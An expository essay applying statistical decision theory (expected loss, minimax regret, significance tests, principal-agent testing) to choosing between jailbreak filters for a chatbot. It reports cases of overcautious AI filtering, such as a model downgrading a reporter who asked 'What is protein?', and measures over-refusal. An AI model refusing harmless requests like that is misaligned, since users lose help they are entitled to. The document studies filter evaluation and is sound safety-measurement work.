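Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much stricter filters because of its abilities in biology and hacking. A reporter who asked it "What is protein?" was downgraded to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that the alternative to a very broad biology filter was to delay general access by weeks or months. A filter that refuses many biology questions may be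 worse than a narrower one but better than no access for anybody. A downgrade also harms the user less than a refusal, so *c* is smaller.

Anthropic's later choices also fit the formula. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) describes widening the safety margin because the model is better at hacking, which raises *h*. Anthropic accepts that the filters will block some harmless uses. Vetted users can get the same model with looser safeguards. Presumably, attacks are rarer among these users and wrongful refusals disrupt their work more, and both favour a looser filter.

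A developer can also reduce over-refusal by changing its rules. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic reports that false positives in cybersecurity fell by 60%, partly because it now allows users to search for software vulnerabilities. The 60% therefore does not measure how much more accurate the filters have become.

### Measuring a half-point change

A test with 250 harmless prompts is far too small to measure a 0.5-point increase in the refusal rate. The testers should expect 1.25 extra refusals on average, and have a 29% chance of seeing none. If they see none, the 95% upper limit on the true increase is still about 1.2 points. At that limit, the break-even ratio would be about 1,240 instead of 520.

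A uniform prior would be a poor choice here, because it would turn zero extra refusals in 250 prompts into an expected increase of 0.4 percentage points. The company would do better to base its prior on the over-refusal rates of earlier filters.

With 5,000 prompts, the testers should expect 25 extra refusals, with a standard error of about 5, so they can estimate the increase to within about 0.2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues found a 0.38-point increase, which corresponds to 19 of their 5,000 conversations and has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

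Beyer and colleagues note that each harmless prompt needs only one reply, which makes larger tests of over-refusal practical, but good prompts are hard to find. They describe XSTest, the source of the balloon question, as challenging and unambiguous but small, and say that larger collections either lack difficult cases or include prompts that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse. One of their examples asks for help with an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. If testers count all refusals of such prompts as mistakes, they will overestimate *r*.

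A small set of difficult prompts can still be useful if the company knows how common such prompts are in its traffic. Suppose A refuses 25 more of 250 difficult prompts than B does, a difference of 10 percentage points. If such prompts make up 1% of harmless requests and the two filters refuse the rest at the same rate, the overall increase is 0.1 points and the break-even ratio falls to about 104. If the company mistakenly used 10 points as *r*, it would get a ratio of about 10,400.

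### Putting a value on harm

The hardest number to set is *h*. One approach is to ask how likely a request would have to be to cause harm before the company would want to refuse it. If that threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the request is an attack that would otherwise succeed, the company is willing to accept 999 wrongful refusals to prevent one successful attack, so *h* is 999 times *c*. In the notation used for the filters, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *h*). Manski derives a threshold of this kind for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill.

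Another approach is to estimate the harm directly. If one success in 100,000 contributes to an incident that does $100 million of damage, the average success does $1,000 of harm, the same as 10,000 wrongful refusals at 10 cents each. The one-in-100,000 rate is mostly guesswork and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The company only needs to know whether *h* is above or below the break-even ratio, not its exact value. It can check this by varying the uncertain inputs, which is called sensitivity analysis. The table shows how many wrongful refusals a successful attack must outweigh for A to be the better choice, assuming a 0.5-point increase in over-refusal and no added running cost.

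| Share of requests that are attacks | A's expected advantage is 9.6 points | A's expected advantage is 3.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 52 | 160 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 520 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,200 | 16,000 |

Suppose the company's staff give estimates from 2,000 to 50,000 for the number of wrongful refusals that would be as bad as one successful attack. If at least one request in 10,000 is an attack, all of them should choose A, whichever prior they use. If only one in 100,000 is, the choice depends on whose estimate the company uses. In this table, the ratio varies by a factor of 100 with the share of attacks, but only by a factor of about three with the choice of prior. The company may therefore learn more by searching its own logs for attacks than by debating the prior.

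When a disagreement about *h* is about facts, such as how often a leaked recipe leads to an injury, the company can average the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If 200 and 5,000 refusals are equally plausible, the average is 2,600, which is enough to justify A even with the sceptical prior and a break-even ratio of 1,600. As with the attack success rates, only the average matters, as long as the uncertainty about *h* is unrelated to how well the filters work.

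Other disagreements are about values, and averaging estimates won't resolve them. Beyer and colleagues point out that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, since norms differ between communities. The harms also fall on different people. Wrongful refusals mostly hurt users and the company, while a successful attack may hurt strangers. A company that counts only its own losses will set *h* too low, which is a reason to involve outsiders or a regulator. Some people would also give safety losses extra weight.

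As with the prior, staff should write down their values of *h* before they see the test results. If all the values lie on the same side of the break-even ratio, staff can agree on a filter without agreeing on *h*. If not, whoever is accountable for the decision has to choose a value and should state it so that others can challenge it.

The company can also look for an option that more people would accept, such as using A only for sensitive topics and B for everything else. Suppose sensitive topics make up 5% of harmless requests but 80% of attacks. If A's effects are the same across topics, this arrangement would add 250 refusals per million requests and prevent 7.7 successful attacks, a break-even ratio of about 32. The advantage would be smaller if most of A's extra refusals were already in those topics, as the chemistry figures suggest they might be.

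## The worst-case regret of each decision rule

The expected-utility argument requires a prior, and the company's staff may not be able to agree on one. Statisticians can also compare the two rules without a prior by calculating each rule's average performance over all the samples the testers might draw, for every pair of true attack success rates the filters might have. This again assumes that the filters differ only in how many attacks they stop. If they differ in other ways, the same method works with net benefit in place of the attack success rate.

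### Judging a rule before seeing the data

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this approach in a 1939 paper and a 1950 book. As Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, the decision-maker first lists the states of nature, which here are all the pairs of true rates that the company considers possible. The decision-maker then chooses a statistical decision function, which assigns an action to every result the test could produce. With 50 attempts per filter, each count can be anything from 0 to 50, so there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible results, and a decision function assigns a filter to each. The empirical success rule and the significance rule are two such functions.

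Wald judged a decision function by its average outcome over repeated samples, separately for each possible state of the world. A function is inadmissible, and nobody has a reason to use it, if another function does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

Suppose the company already knows B's true rate and tests only A. *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, a set of lecture slides by Manski, applies a 1956 theorem to this kind of problem. The admissible rules are exactly those with a cut-off, which adopt A if fewer than a certain number of attacks succeed and keep B if more do. Adopting A whenever the number of successful attacks is even is therefore inadmissible. But the empirical success rule, the significance rule and a policy of never switching all have cut-offs, so admissibility does not settle the dispute between them.

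Wald favoured the maximin criterion for choosing among admissible rules without a prior. It selects the rule with the best worst-case average outcome, but it works badly here. Suppose the company knows that B lets through 22% of attacks. Any rule that could lead it to adopt A has some chance of doing so when A is worse, and the average attack success rate is then above 22%. The company can guarantee 22% only by never switching, so a maximin decision-maker would keep B even if A had stopped every one of 50,000 attempts.

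The statistician Leonard Savage called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and objected that it can make any amount of evidence irrelevant. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves that ignoring all the data is maximin-optimal in a general class of problems where even unlimited data might not reveal which option is better.

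Savage proposed minimax regret instead. A rule's regret in a given state is the gap between its average outcome and the outcome of the better filter in that state. Its maximum regret is the largest such gap across all states, and the minimax regret rule is the one with the smallest maximum regret. If both filters let through 90% of attacks, the outcome is bad but the regret is zero, because choosing the other filter would not have helped.

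### Why regret is the chance of a mistake times its size

Suppose the true attack success rates are 12% for A and 22% for B, and a rule leads the company to keep B with probability *e*. The average attack success rate, in percent, is then 12 × (1 − *e*) + 22 × *e*, or 12 + 10*e*. Always keeping A would give 12%, so the regret is 10*e* percentage points, which is the difference between the two rates times the probability of a wrong choice.

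With 50 attempts per filter, the significance rule misses this improvement about 74% of the time, for a regret of 7.4 points. The empirical success rule picks the wrong filter about 9% of the time, for a regret of 0.9 points.

If B is better by the same margin, the empirical success rule again has a regret of 0.9 points, while the significance rule almost never picks the worse filter. The significance rule therefore protects very well against switching to a worse filter but does very little to prevent keeping one.

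This product is central to Manski's case against testing, which he also makes in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019). A 74% chance of missing an improvement hardly matters if the improvement is a tenth of a point, but it matters a great deal if the improvement is ten points. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, therefore describe power as at most loosely connected to effective treatment choice.

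### The maximum regret of three rules

The company doesn't know the true rates, so it needs to find the largest regret each rule could have. Let *d* be A's true advantage and *s* the standard error of the observed difference. In reasonably large samples, the observed difference follows a bell curve centred on *d* with standard deviation *s*.

1. Each rule switches to A if its observed lead exceeds *c* standard errors. For the empirical success rule, *c* is 0. For a one-sided test at the 5% level it is 1.645. For a company that switches only when a two-sided 5% test favours A, it is 1.96.
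2. If A is better, the company makes a mistake when the observed lead falls short of *cs*. The probability of this is Φ(*c* − *d*/*s*), where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point.
3. The regret is therefore *d* × Φ(*c* − *d*/*s*). Writing *t* for *d*/*s* turns this into *s* × *t*Φ(*c* − *t*), so the maximum is a fixed multiple of *s*.
4. When *t* is close to zero, the filters are nearly equal and a mistake does little harm. When *t* is large, mistakes are rare. The regret is largest in between, where Φ(*c* − *t*) = *t*φ(*c* − *t*), with φ the height of the bell curve.

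Solving the last equation numerically gives these results.

| Rule for switching to A | Maximum regret | A's true advantage at the maximum | Chance of wrongly keeping B there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any observed lead (empirical success) | 0.17*s* | 0.75*s* | 23% |
| One-sided 5% test | 0.84*s* | 1.46*s* | 57% |
| Two-sided 5% test in A's favour | 1.03*s* | 1.64*s* | 62% |

The table covers states in which A is better. When B is better, the empirical success rule has the same maximum regret, because it treats the filters alike. The two tests have much smaller maximums, below 0.01*s*, so the figures in the table are the overall maximums.

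The standard error is largest when both true rates are near 50%. With 50 attempts per filter, it is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1, or 10 points. The maximum regret is then 1.7 points for the empirical success rule, 8.4 for the one-sided test and 10.3 for the two-sided test. The rules reach these maximums when A is truly better by 7.5, 14.6 and 16.4 points, respectively. The maximums fall to about 1.3, 6.2 and 7.6 points with the standard error of 7.4 points estimated from the company's own sample.

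More data would reduce all three maximum regrets but leave their ratios unchanged. The two-sided test has six times the maximum regret of the empirical success rule at any sample size for which the bell curve is a good approximation. Because *s* is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a company that used the two-sided test would need about 36 times as many attempts to match the empirical success rule's maximum regret.

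Manski and Tetenov obtained similar results by calculating regret over a grid of possible success rates. Manski reports that, for a trial with 145 patients per treatment, they found a maximum regret of 0.01 for the empirical success rule and 0.05 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The multiples of *s* above give 0.010 and 0.049.

### What economists have proved about the empirical success rule

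These calculations compare only three rules, and another rule might do better than all of them. Economists have proved several results on this since 2004, each under different conditions.

In 2004 Manski published an upper limit on the maximum regret of the empirical success rule. It applies to a randomised experiment in which every outcome is observed and lies on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be a graded harm score as well as a yes or no. The proof, summarised in Manski's slides, relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far the average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If the true difference is *d*, the probability of a wrong choice is at most exp(−2*d*²/(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B)), where *n*_A and *n*_B are the sample sizes. Multiplying by *d* and finding the largest value gives

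maximum regret ≤ ½ × *e*^(−½) × √(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B),

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.

With 50 attempts per filter, Hoeffding's inequality limits the regret to about 6.1 points. This is far above the 1.7 points from the bell curve, because the inequality covers every possible distribution of outcomes. But the limit holds for samples of any size, and it is still below the one-sided test's worst-case regret of 8.4 points.

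*Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) derives an exact minimax-regret rule for small samples, meaning that no other rule has a smaller maximum regret. The result covers two options with yes-or-no outcomes, the same number of tests on each, no information that distinguishes one case from another, and no prior restrictions on the true rates. Under these conditions, the empirical success rule with a coin toss for ties achieves minimax regret.

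Stoye treated the decision as a game in which the company chooses a decision rule and an imaginary opponent chooses the true rates to maximize the company's regret. With 50 attempts per filter, the opponent's best strategy is to give one filter an attack success rate of about 46% and the other about 54%, deciding which gets which by a coin toss. Even if the company knew this strategy, it could do no better than choosing the filter with fewer successful attacks. A formula in Stoye (2007), *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, gives the resulting regret as 1.7 points, the same as the bell-curve approximation.

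When the filters get unequal numbers of attempts, the minimax regret rule can differ from picking the filter with the lower observed jailbreak rate. Suppose the testers had tossed a coin for each of the 100 attempts, and 45 had gone to A and 55 to B. Stoye's minimax regret rule for this design subtracts each filter's successful jailbreaks from its blocked ones and picks the filter with the larger result. If six attacks succeeded against A and eleven against B, the results would be 39 − 6 = 33 and 44 − 11 = 33. The company would have to toss a coin, although A's observed rate is 13% and B's is 20%. The rule favors a filter that blocks most attacks if it is tested more often, which is a poor reason to choose it. Testers can avoid this problem by giving both filters the same number of attempts.

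Stoye also considered the case where a new option is tested against an old one whose true success rate is known. He found that the empirical success rule is then a good approximation to the minimax regret rule. For graded outcomes, he randomly converted each score to a yes or no (a score of 0.7 becomes a yes with probability 70%) and applied the yes-or-no rule to the results.

All of this assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the real ones. Stoye's 2007 paper instead assumes that the sample represents only a known share of the population and that nothing is known about the rest. With 100 attempts in total, the company should still follow the empirical success rule if the pool represents at least about 89% of real attacks. If it represents only 80%, no rule has a maximum regret below 10 points, because one filter might stop all the unrepresented attacks and the other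 none of them. Beyond about 25 attempts, more data from the same pool would not reduce this figure. The minimax regret rule also becomes partly random. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough uncertainty of this kind, all minimax regret rules sometimes randomise.

*Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (Hirano and Porter, 2006; published in *Econometrica* in 2009) proves a more general result for large samples. The result doesn't require yes-or-no outcomes or even a randomised experiment. Its main conditions are that unlimited data would reveal the true difference and that the estimate of that difference approximately follows a bell curve. The decision-maker should then choose whichever option the most precise available estimate favours.

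Hirano and Porter focus on true differences about the size of the standard error. When the difference is larger, any sensible rule chooses correctly once the sample is big enough, so those cases don't help distinguish between rules. They note that their result therefore concerns the worst case among nearly equal options, and that a different rule could have the smallest maximum regret over all possible states. They also observe that their rule is less conservative than conventional significance tests.

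*A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* generalises Stoye's small-sample rule to any finite number of options with matched samples, and *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* does the same for Hirano and Porter's large-sample result. A company with 30 filters can therefore choose the one with the best result without deciding which pairs to test. Manski points out that the standard theory of testing covers only two treatments and that statisticians have struggled to extend it sensibly.

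The results depend on aiming for the best average outcome. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2026) studies decision-makers who care about a quantile of outcomes, such as the median. When they compare a new treatment with an old one whose quantile is known, the only optimal rule is often to ignore the data and always choose the same treatment. For the company, the average is the right target as long as every successful jailbreak does the same harm.

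### The empirical success rule as a test at the 50% level

Manski points out that every rule for choosing between two options is mathematically a test, which answers the possible objection that a company that ignores significance has given up on statistical discipline. Any such rule divides the 2,601 possible results into those that lead to A and those that lead to B. The company can describe the results that lead to B as those for which it accepts the hypothesis that B is at least as good as A. It is therefore choosing between tests with different error rates.

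The empirical success rule is roughly a one-sided test at the 50% level. If the filters are equally good, A is as likely to come out ahead as B, so the company switches exactly half the time if it tosses a coin for ties. If it keeps B after a tie, it switches slightly less often. For example, when both true rates are 17%, about one test in ten ends in a tie, so the company would switch about 45% of the time.

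The maximum regret of 0.17*s* already accounts for both how often the company would switch wrongly and how much it would lose, so a 50% chance of a Type I error is less reckless than it sounds.

The same reasoning explains why the level should be 50%. Raising the cut-off above zero makes the company more likely to keep B in every state, which increases the regret wherever A is better. Lowering it below zero increases the regret wherever B is better. At a cut-off of zero, the maximum regret is the same whether A or B is better, so moving the cut-off in either direction raises the overall maximum. For example, a one-sided test at the 20% level has a maximum regret of about 0.44*s* when A is better and 0.05*s* when B is better.

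This assumes that losing a point by wrongly switching is as bad as losing one by wrongly staying. *Statistical Treatment Choice Based on Asymmetric Minimax Regret Criteria* (2012) examines the case where one is worse than the other.

### Objections to minimax regret

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose attackers will mostly use either role-play or coded text, and the company has no idea which. The company knows exactly how often each kind of attack succeeds against three filters, and the table gives these hypothetical rates.

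| Filter | Mostly role-play | Mostly coded text | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 24% | 8 points | 14 points |
| B | 20% | 16% | 10 points | 10 points |
| C | 40% | 10% | | 30 points |

If only A and B are available, the company should choose A, because its maximum regret is 8 points and B's is 10. Adding C lowers the best possible rate against coded text from 16% to 10%, so A's maximum regret rises to 14 points while B's stays at 10. The company should now choose B, although A and B have not changed and it still rejects C.

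Chernoff thought that no reasonable criterion could behave like this. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that such consistency conditions are not a sound basis for judging a criterion without looking at the context. Manski, more practically, asks what harm the inconsistency does to the decision-maker. He notes that when the minimax regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Choosing B isn't a plain mistake, because B does beat A against coded text.

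I can't find a way to make this reply fully convincing for the three filters, because a company that considers the two kinds of attack equally likely would choose A from either menu.

 Chernoff's objection has less force for the company's original decision, where A and B are the only candidates.

Stoye himself raised another problem with the minimax regret rule. Suppose the company sorts the attempts into ten topics and can use a different filter for each. Without assumptions about how the topics are related, under this rule it would choose the filter for each topic using only the attempts on that topic. With five attempts per filter in each topic, the maximum regret rises from 1.7 points to more than 5. If the company sorted the attempts so finely that most categories had none, it would ignore almost all its data. Stoye thought this cast doubt on the criterion, since no doctor would disregard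 everything learned from one group of patients when treating another.

His later work, which Manski summarises, remedies this by letting the decision-maker limit how much the true rates may differ between groups. If the limit is tight enough, the minimax regret rule pools all the data, and the company again compares six with eleven. But the company has to justify the limit, which requires some of the same judgement as choosing a prior.

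Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object to averaging regret over samples because the resulting choice can be too sensitive to chance. Under the empirical success rule, a difference of two successful jailbreaks can move all of the company's traffic from one filter to the other. They propose averaging the square of regret, which gives large losses more weight. The best rule then splits cases between the options in shares that reflect the strength of the evidence. A company that accepted this argument would send some of its traffic through each filter, which neither the empirical success rule nor the significance rule recommends.

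Many Bayesians reject averaging over samples. The company has already seen six and eleven, they argue, so results it could have seen but didn't are irrelevant. James Berger, a Bayesian statistician, called taking them into account "bizarre". Manski answers that anyone who plans a test has to consider results that haven't happened yet, and that the Bayesian approach requires a credible prior, which people often lack. The disagreement matters less if the company has a prior. Under fairly general conditions, choosing the rule with the best average performance over both the prior and the possible samples leads to the same decision as updating the prior on the actual result.

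Finally, maximum regret may depend on states that nobody considers likely. The imaginary opponent in Stoye's game chooses rates of 46% and 54%, but few companies would expect such rates from filters that let through 12% and 22% of attacks in a test. The company can exclude states it considers impossible. If it is sure that both rates are below 25%, the maximum regret falls to about 1.4 points for the empirical success rule and 8 points for the two-sided test, so the comparison between the rules hardly changes.

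The next table shows the regret in each state instead of only the maximum, for 50 attempts per filter and a standard error of 10 points. The significance rule uses the two-sided test. All figures are in percentage points.

| True difference between the filters | Empirical success rule, whichever is better | Significance rule if A is better | Significance rule if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
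| 5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 9.7 | less than 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 4.5 | less than 0.01 |

The significance rule does better in every state where B is the better filter, and worse in every state where A is. Anyone who defends the rule by saying that its worst states are unlikely therefore has to give a prior probability that A is better. If the true difference is 10 points in either direction, the significance rule has the lower average regret only if that probability is below about 19%.

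## Arguments for a burden of proof on the new measure

The regret calculations count a percentage point lost by wrongly switching to A the same as a point lost by wrongly keeping B. Many people would consider the first loss worse, because engineers already know B's faults and a manager will get more blame for replacing a working filter with a worse one than for leaving a mediocre filter alone.

### When a wrong switch is worse

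Suppose the company multiplies every point lost by wrongly switching by a weight *K*, and does not weight the points lost by wrongly keeping B. The same bell-curve calculation as before gives the value of *K* that would make a one-sided 5% test the best rule.

1. The company switches if A's observed lead exceeds *c* standard errors, where *c* is 1.645 for this test. The maximum regret when A is better is still 0.837*s*.
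2. If B is better by *t* standard errors, the company wrongly switches with probability Φ(−*c* − *t*). The weighted regret is *K* × *s* × *t*Φ(−*c* − *t*), which is never more than *K* × 0.0082*s*. It is largest when B is better by 0.41 standard errors, where the test leads to a switch about 2% of the time.
3. Raising *c* increases the first maximum and lowers the second, so the overall maximum is smallest when the two are equal. This requires *K* = 0.837/0.0082, or about 102.

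The economist Aleksey Tetenov worked out the theory behind this calculation in *Statistical Treatment Choice Based on Asymmetric Minimax Regret Criteria*. Tetenov's *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) gives the resulting weights as 102 for a 5% test and 970 for a 1% test. The table adds some other weights and the lead A would need in the company's test, where the standard error is 7.4 points.

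| Weight on a wrong switch | Equivalent one-sided test | Observed lead A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | any lead |
| 3 | 34% | 3 points |
| 10 | 20% | 6 points |
| 41 | 9% | 10 points |
| 102 | 5% | 12 points |
| 280 | 2.5% (a two-sided 5% test in A's favour) | 15 points |
| 970 | 1% | 17 points |

With six and eleven successful attacks, the company should keep B only if it considers wrongly switching at least 41 times as bad as wrongly keeping B. The expected-loss calculation with uniform priors gave a threshold of 29, so under both methods, keeping B is justified only if the company considers wrongly switching to be much the worse mistake.

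The conventional error rates of 5% and 20% make a Type I error look only four times as bad as a Type II error. The implied weight is much larger because error rates leave out the size of the mistakes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) counts this omission among the flaws of testing. A 5% test leads to a wrong switch mostly when the filters are nearly equal and the switch does little harm, but it often leads to keeping B when A is much better.

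A textbook defence of the 5% level avoids the figure of 102 by ignoring how much better one filter is than the other. It gives *K* penalty points for any wrong switch and one point for any wrong refusal to switch. If the filters are almost equal, a 5% test switches 5% of the time when B is slightly better and stays 95% of the time when A is slightly better. The expected penalties are equal when *K* is 19. Tetenov objects that this penalises someone who approves a very slightly worse treatment as much as someone who approves a much worse one.

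A weight of 102 would mean that one extra successful attack after a switch is as bad as 102 attacks that A would have prevented. The victims would have little reason to agree. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal missed gain, doesn't justify such a weight either. Tetenov calculates that a loss-aversion factor of 3 would lead to a test at the 34% significance level, which A passes easily.

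A better reason to be cautious about A is that it may have a fault that its 50 test attempts didn't reveal, whereas filter B has been in use for some time. Suppose such a fault would let through 80% of attacks. With the uniform priors, the company should keep B if it thinks the chance of a fault is above about 14%. With the sceptical prior, which shrinks A's advantage to 3.1 points, a chance of about 5% is enough. An engineer who has seen many new filters fail could reasonably believe either figure. The p-value of 0.18 measures neither the chance of a hidden fault nor its size. Running A on a small share of real traffic for a week might reveal a fault that 500 more attempts of the same kind could miss.

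The installed option is also not always the safer one. If the chatbot has no filter, and attacks succeed 11 times in 50 without one and 6 times in 50 with filter A, the significance rule would leave the chatbot unprotected. A weight of 102 on wrongly adding the filter would make sense only if the filter itself could do great harm.

Sometimes the new option is the riskier one. Suppose the company wants to loosen a filter to reduce over-refusal, and the looser version lets through 11 attacks in 50 where the current one lets through 6. If the company abandons the change only when the increase in attacks is significant, it will go ahead, because the p-value is still 0.18. Whether the test protects users or exposes them therefore depends on which claim the company requires someone to prove. A cautious company should give extra weight to the mistake that does more harm or is harder to reverse,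 whichever option is new.

### Goals other than the best average result

The case for the empirical success rule assumes that the company wants to minimize the average number of successful attacks. Economists have studied several other goals, some of which lead to different rules.

One concern is that the empirical success rule reacts too strongly to a single result. Kitagawa and colleagues imagine a new treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success is worth +1, a failure is worth −1, and the old treatment is worth 0. The empirical success rule gives the new treatment to everyone, but would give it to no one if one success had been a failure. The rule they propose, which is based on averaging the square of regret, gives the new treatment to 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

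The share of traffic sent through A is 1/(1 + *e*^(−2.46*t*)), where *t* is A's observed lead in standard errors. Filter A's lead is 1.34 standard errors, so the company would send about 96% of its traffic through A and 4% through B. This split is much closer to the empirical success rule than to the significance rule, which sends everything through B.

Kitagawa and colleagues also simulate a new option that is truly better by one standard error. They measure regret so that choosing the old option for everyone has a regret of 1.

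| | Empirical success rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Average squared regret | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Chance of a regret above 0.95 | 16% | 1.4% |

The mixed rule makes very bad results rare but raises the average regret by almost a third. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether one large mistake is worse than several small ones with the same total harm. For a company that makes many such decisions and counts every successful attack equally, the rule isn't worthwhile. Splitting traffic between two filters would also let an attacker with several accounts try each one until a request reached the weaker filter.

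A company might instead care most about its worst replies. Suppose testers score the safety of each reply from 0 to 1, and the company wants to raise the 10th percentile, the score that about 90% of replies reach or exceed. If the company knows that filter B's 10th percentile is 0.8, a result proved by Guggenberger and colleagues implies that it should ignore any test of A and keep B. Keeping B has a maximum regret of 0.2, because no filter can score above 1. Every rule that might lead to a switch, including the empirical success rule, has a maximum regret of at least 0.8.

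This happens because a percentile can jump. Suppose B scores zero on just under 10% of replies and 0.8 on the rest. Even a small chance of switching to a worse filter can push the overall share of zeros past 10%, which drops the 10th percentile from 0.8 to 0.

The result supports a presumption in favor of the new filter just as well as it supports a burden of proof on it. If B's 10th percentile were 0.3, always switching would have the smallest maximum regret, so the company should adopt A without looking at the data. If the company knows neither filter's percentile and tests both, Guggenberger and colleagues find that every rule has the same maximum regret of 1, which makes the significance rule no better or worse than a coin toss. A company that cares about its worst replies would do better to give them more weight in its harm score and then compare averages.

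The medical principle "first, do no harm" suggests another goal. On one reading, it is worse to cause the death of a patient who would have survived untreated than to fail to save one who would have died. The company could similarly give extra weight to attacks that A lets through but B would have stopped.

The company can't tell from its test how common attacks that beat A but not B are, because the two filters faced different attempts. Suppose the true attack success rates are 12% against A and 22% against B. If the filters fail on entirely different attacks, switching to A would let through a new 12% and stop 22%. If every attack that beats A also beats B, switching would let through nothing new and stop 10%. If the company gives newly successful attacks twice the weight of newly stopped ones, it should keep B in the first case (24 against 22) and switch in the second (0 against 10).

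Testers can measure how much the two filters' failures overlap by running the same attempts against both and counting how often only one fails, repeating each attempt a few times if the model's replies vary. Doctors can rarely do this, since they can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. So safety-first goals can justify keeping B with a much smaller weight than 102, but the company would need to know the overlap. It would also have to explain why an attack should count double because an older filter would have stopped it, when the victim suffers the same harm either way.

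### Developers who choose what to submit

The arguments so far are about how to choose between two given filters. In practice, somebody decided to submit A for testing, and that person may know more about its quality than the decision-maker does. This is a much better argument for strict thresholds.

In Tetenov's model, a regulator announces in advance what test result it will require. A developer, who already knows whether its product is any good, then decides whether to pay *c* for a trial. If the product passes, the developer earns *b*, even if the product is worthless. A developer with a worthless product will pay for a trial only if the chance of passing, multiplied by *b*, is greater than *c*. The regulator can deter such developers by making that chance smaller than *c*/*b*, which is the same as using a significance test at level *c*/*b*.

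The test works as a deterrent. Worthless products don't fail it, because nobody submits them.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example. A trial costs $10 million, an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing and an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average, so it won't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. If the regulator lowered an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5%, testing one would again lose money on average.

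They apply the same reasoning to simplified versions of the standards used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assume the final trials cost $50 million in total, a fairly low figure, because a company hoping to pass by luck would choose cheap trials. Dividing this cost by a placebo's chance of approval gives the profit from approval above which a company would expect to make money by testing a placebo.

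| Simplified standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit above which testing a placebo pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial, significant at the 1% level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The strictest standard deters companies from submitting placebos unless the drug would be among the most profitable, while the loosest fails to deter them even for many ordinary drugs. Bates and colleagues therefore worry about proposals to relax approval thresholds based only on harms and benefits to patients. A looser threshold would help patients if companies kept submitting the same drugs, but companies might respond by submitting worse ones.

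This theory justifies significance tests but not any fixed level. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the right level for an average final-stage drug trial at around 15%, which makes the conventional 5% too strict. The calculation, shown in Tetenov (2017), *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, uses an average trial cost of $119.2 million and average earnings of about $802 million per approved drug, estimated from what companies spend on research for each one. A drug in the top tenth by sales earns 5.5 times as much, which lowers the right level to 2.7% and makes 5% too lenient.

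Both models assume a regulator who prepares for the worst mix of products. Bates and colleagues prove that this regulator gets the best worst-case result exactly when nobody can expect to profit from submitting a worthless product. The regulator is using the maximin criterion, which was useless for the company's own choice because it recommended never switching. It works here because a strict threshold changes which products the regulator sees.

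The worst mix is one where almost every potential product is worthless. Tetenov considers this a reasonable assumption, since anyone can think up thousands of bad ideas and nobody sees how many the threshold has deterred. But he shows that a regulator who expects some good products should always set a looser threshold than *c*/*b*. This lets through a few slightly harmful products, but also more good ones. The best threshold approaches *c*/*b* only as the share of bad products approaches 100%.

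Deterrence can also fail if developers are unsure how good their products are. In one of Tetenov's examples, a trial costs 0.5 and approval earns the developer nothing for a harmful product, 1 for a neutral one and 10 for a very good one. The formula sets the threshold at 50%. If a product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being very good, the developer can still expect a profit of 0.34 from the trial because the payoff for a very good product is so large, but the regulator can expect a loss of 0.06.

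The regulator can make approval a matter of degree. Bates and colleagues let the developer's permitted profit grow with an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is worthless. If the permitted profit is the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, a worthless product can't make money on average. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to trials that developers can stop whenever they like.

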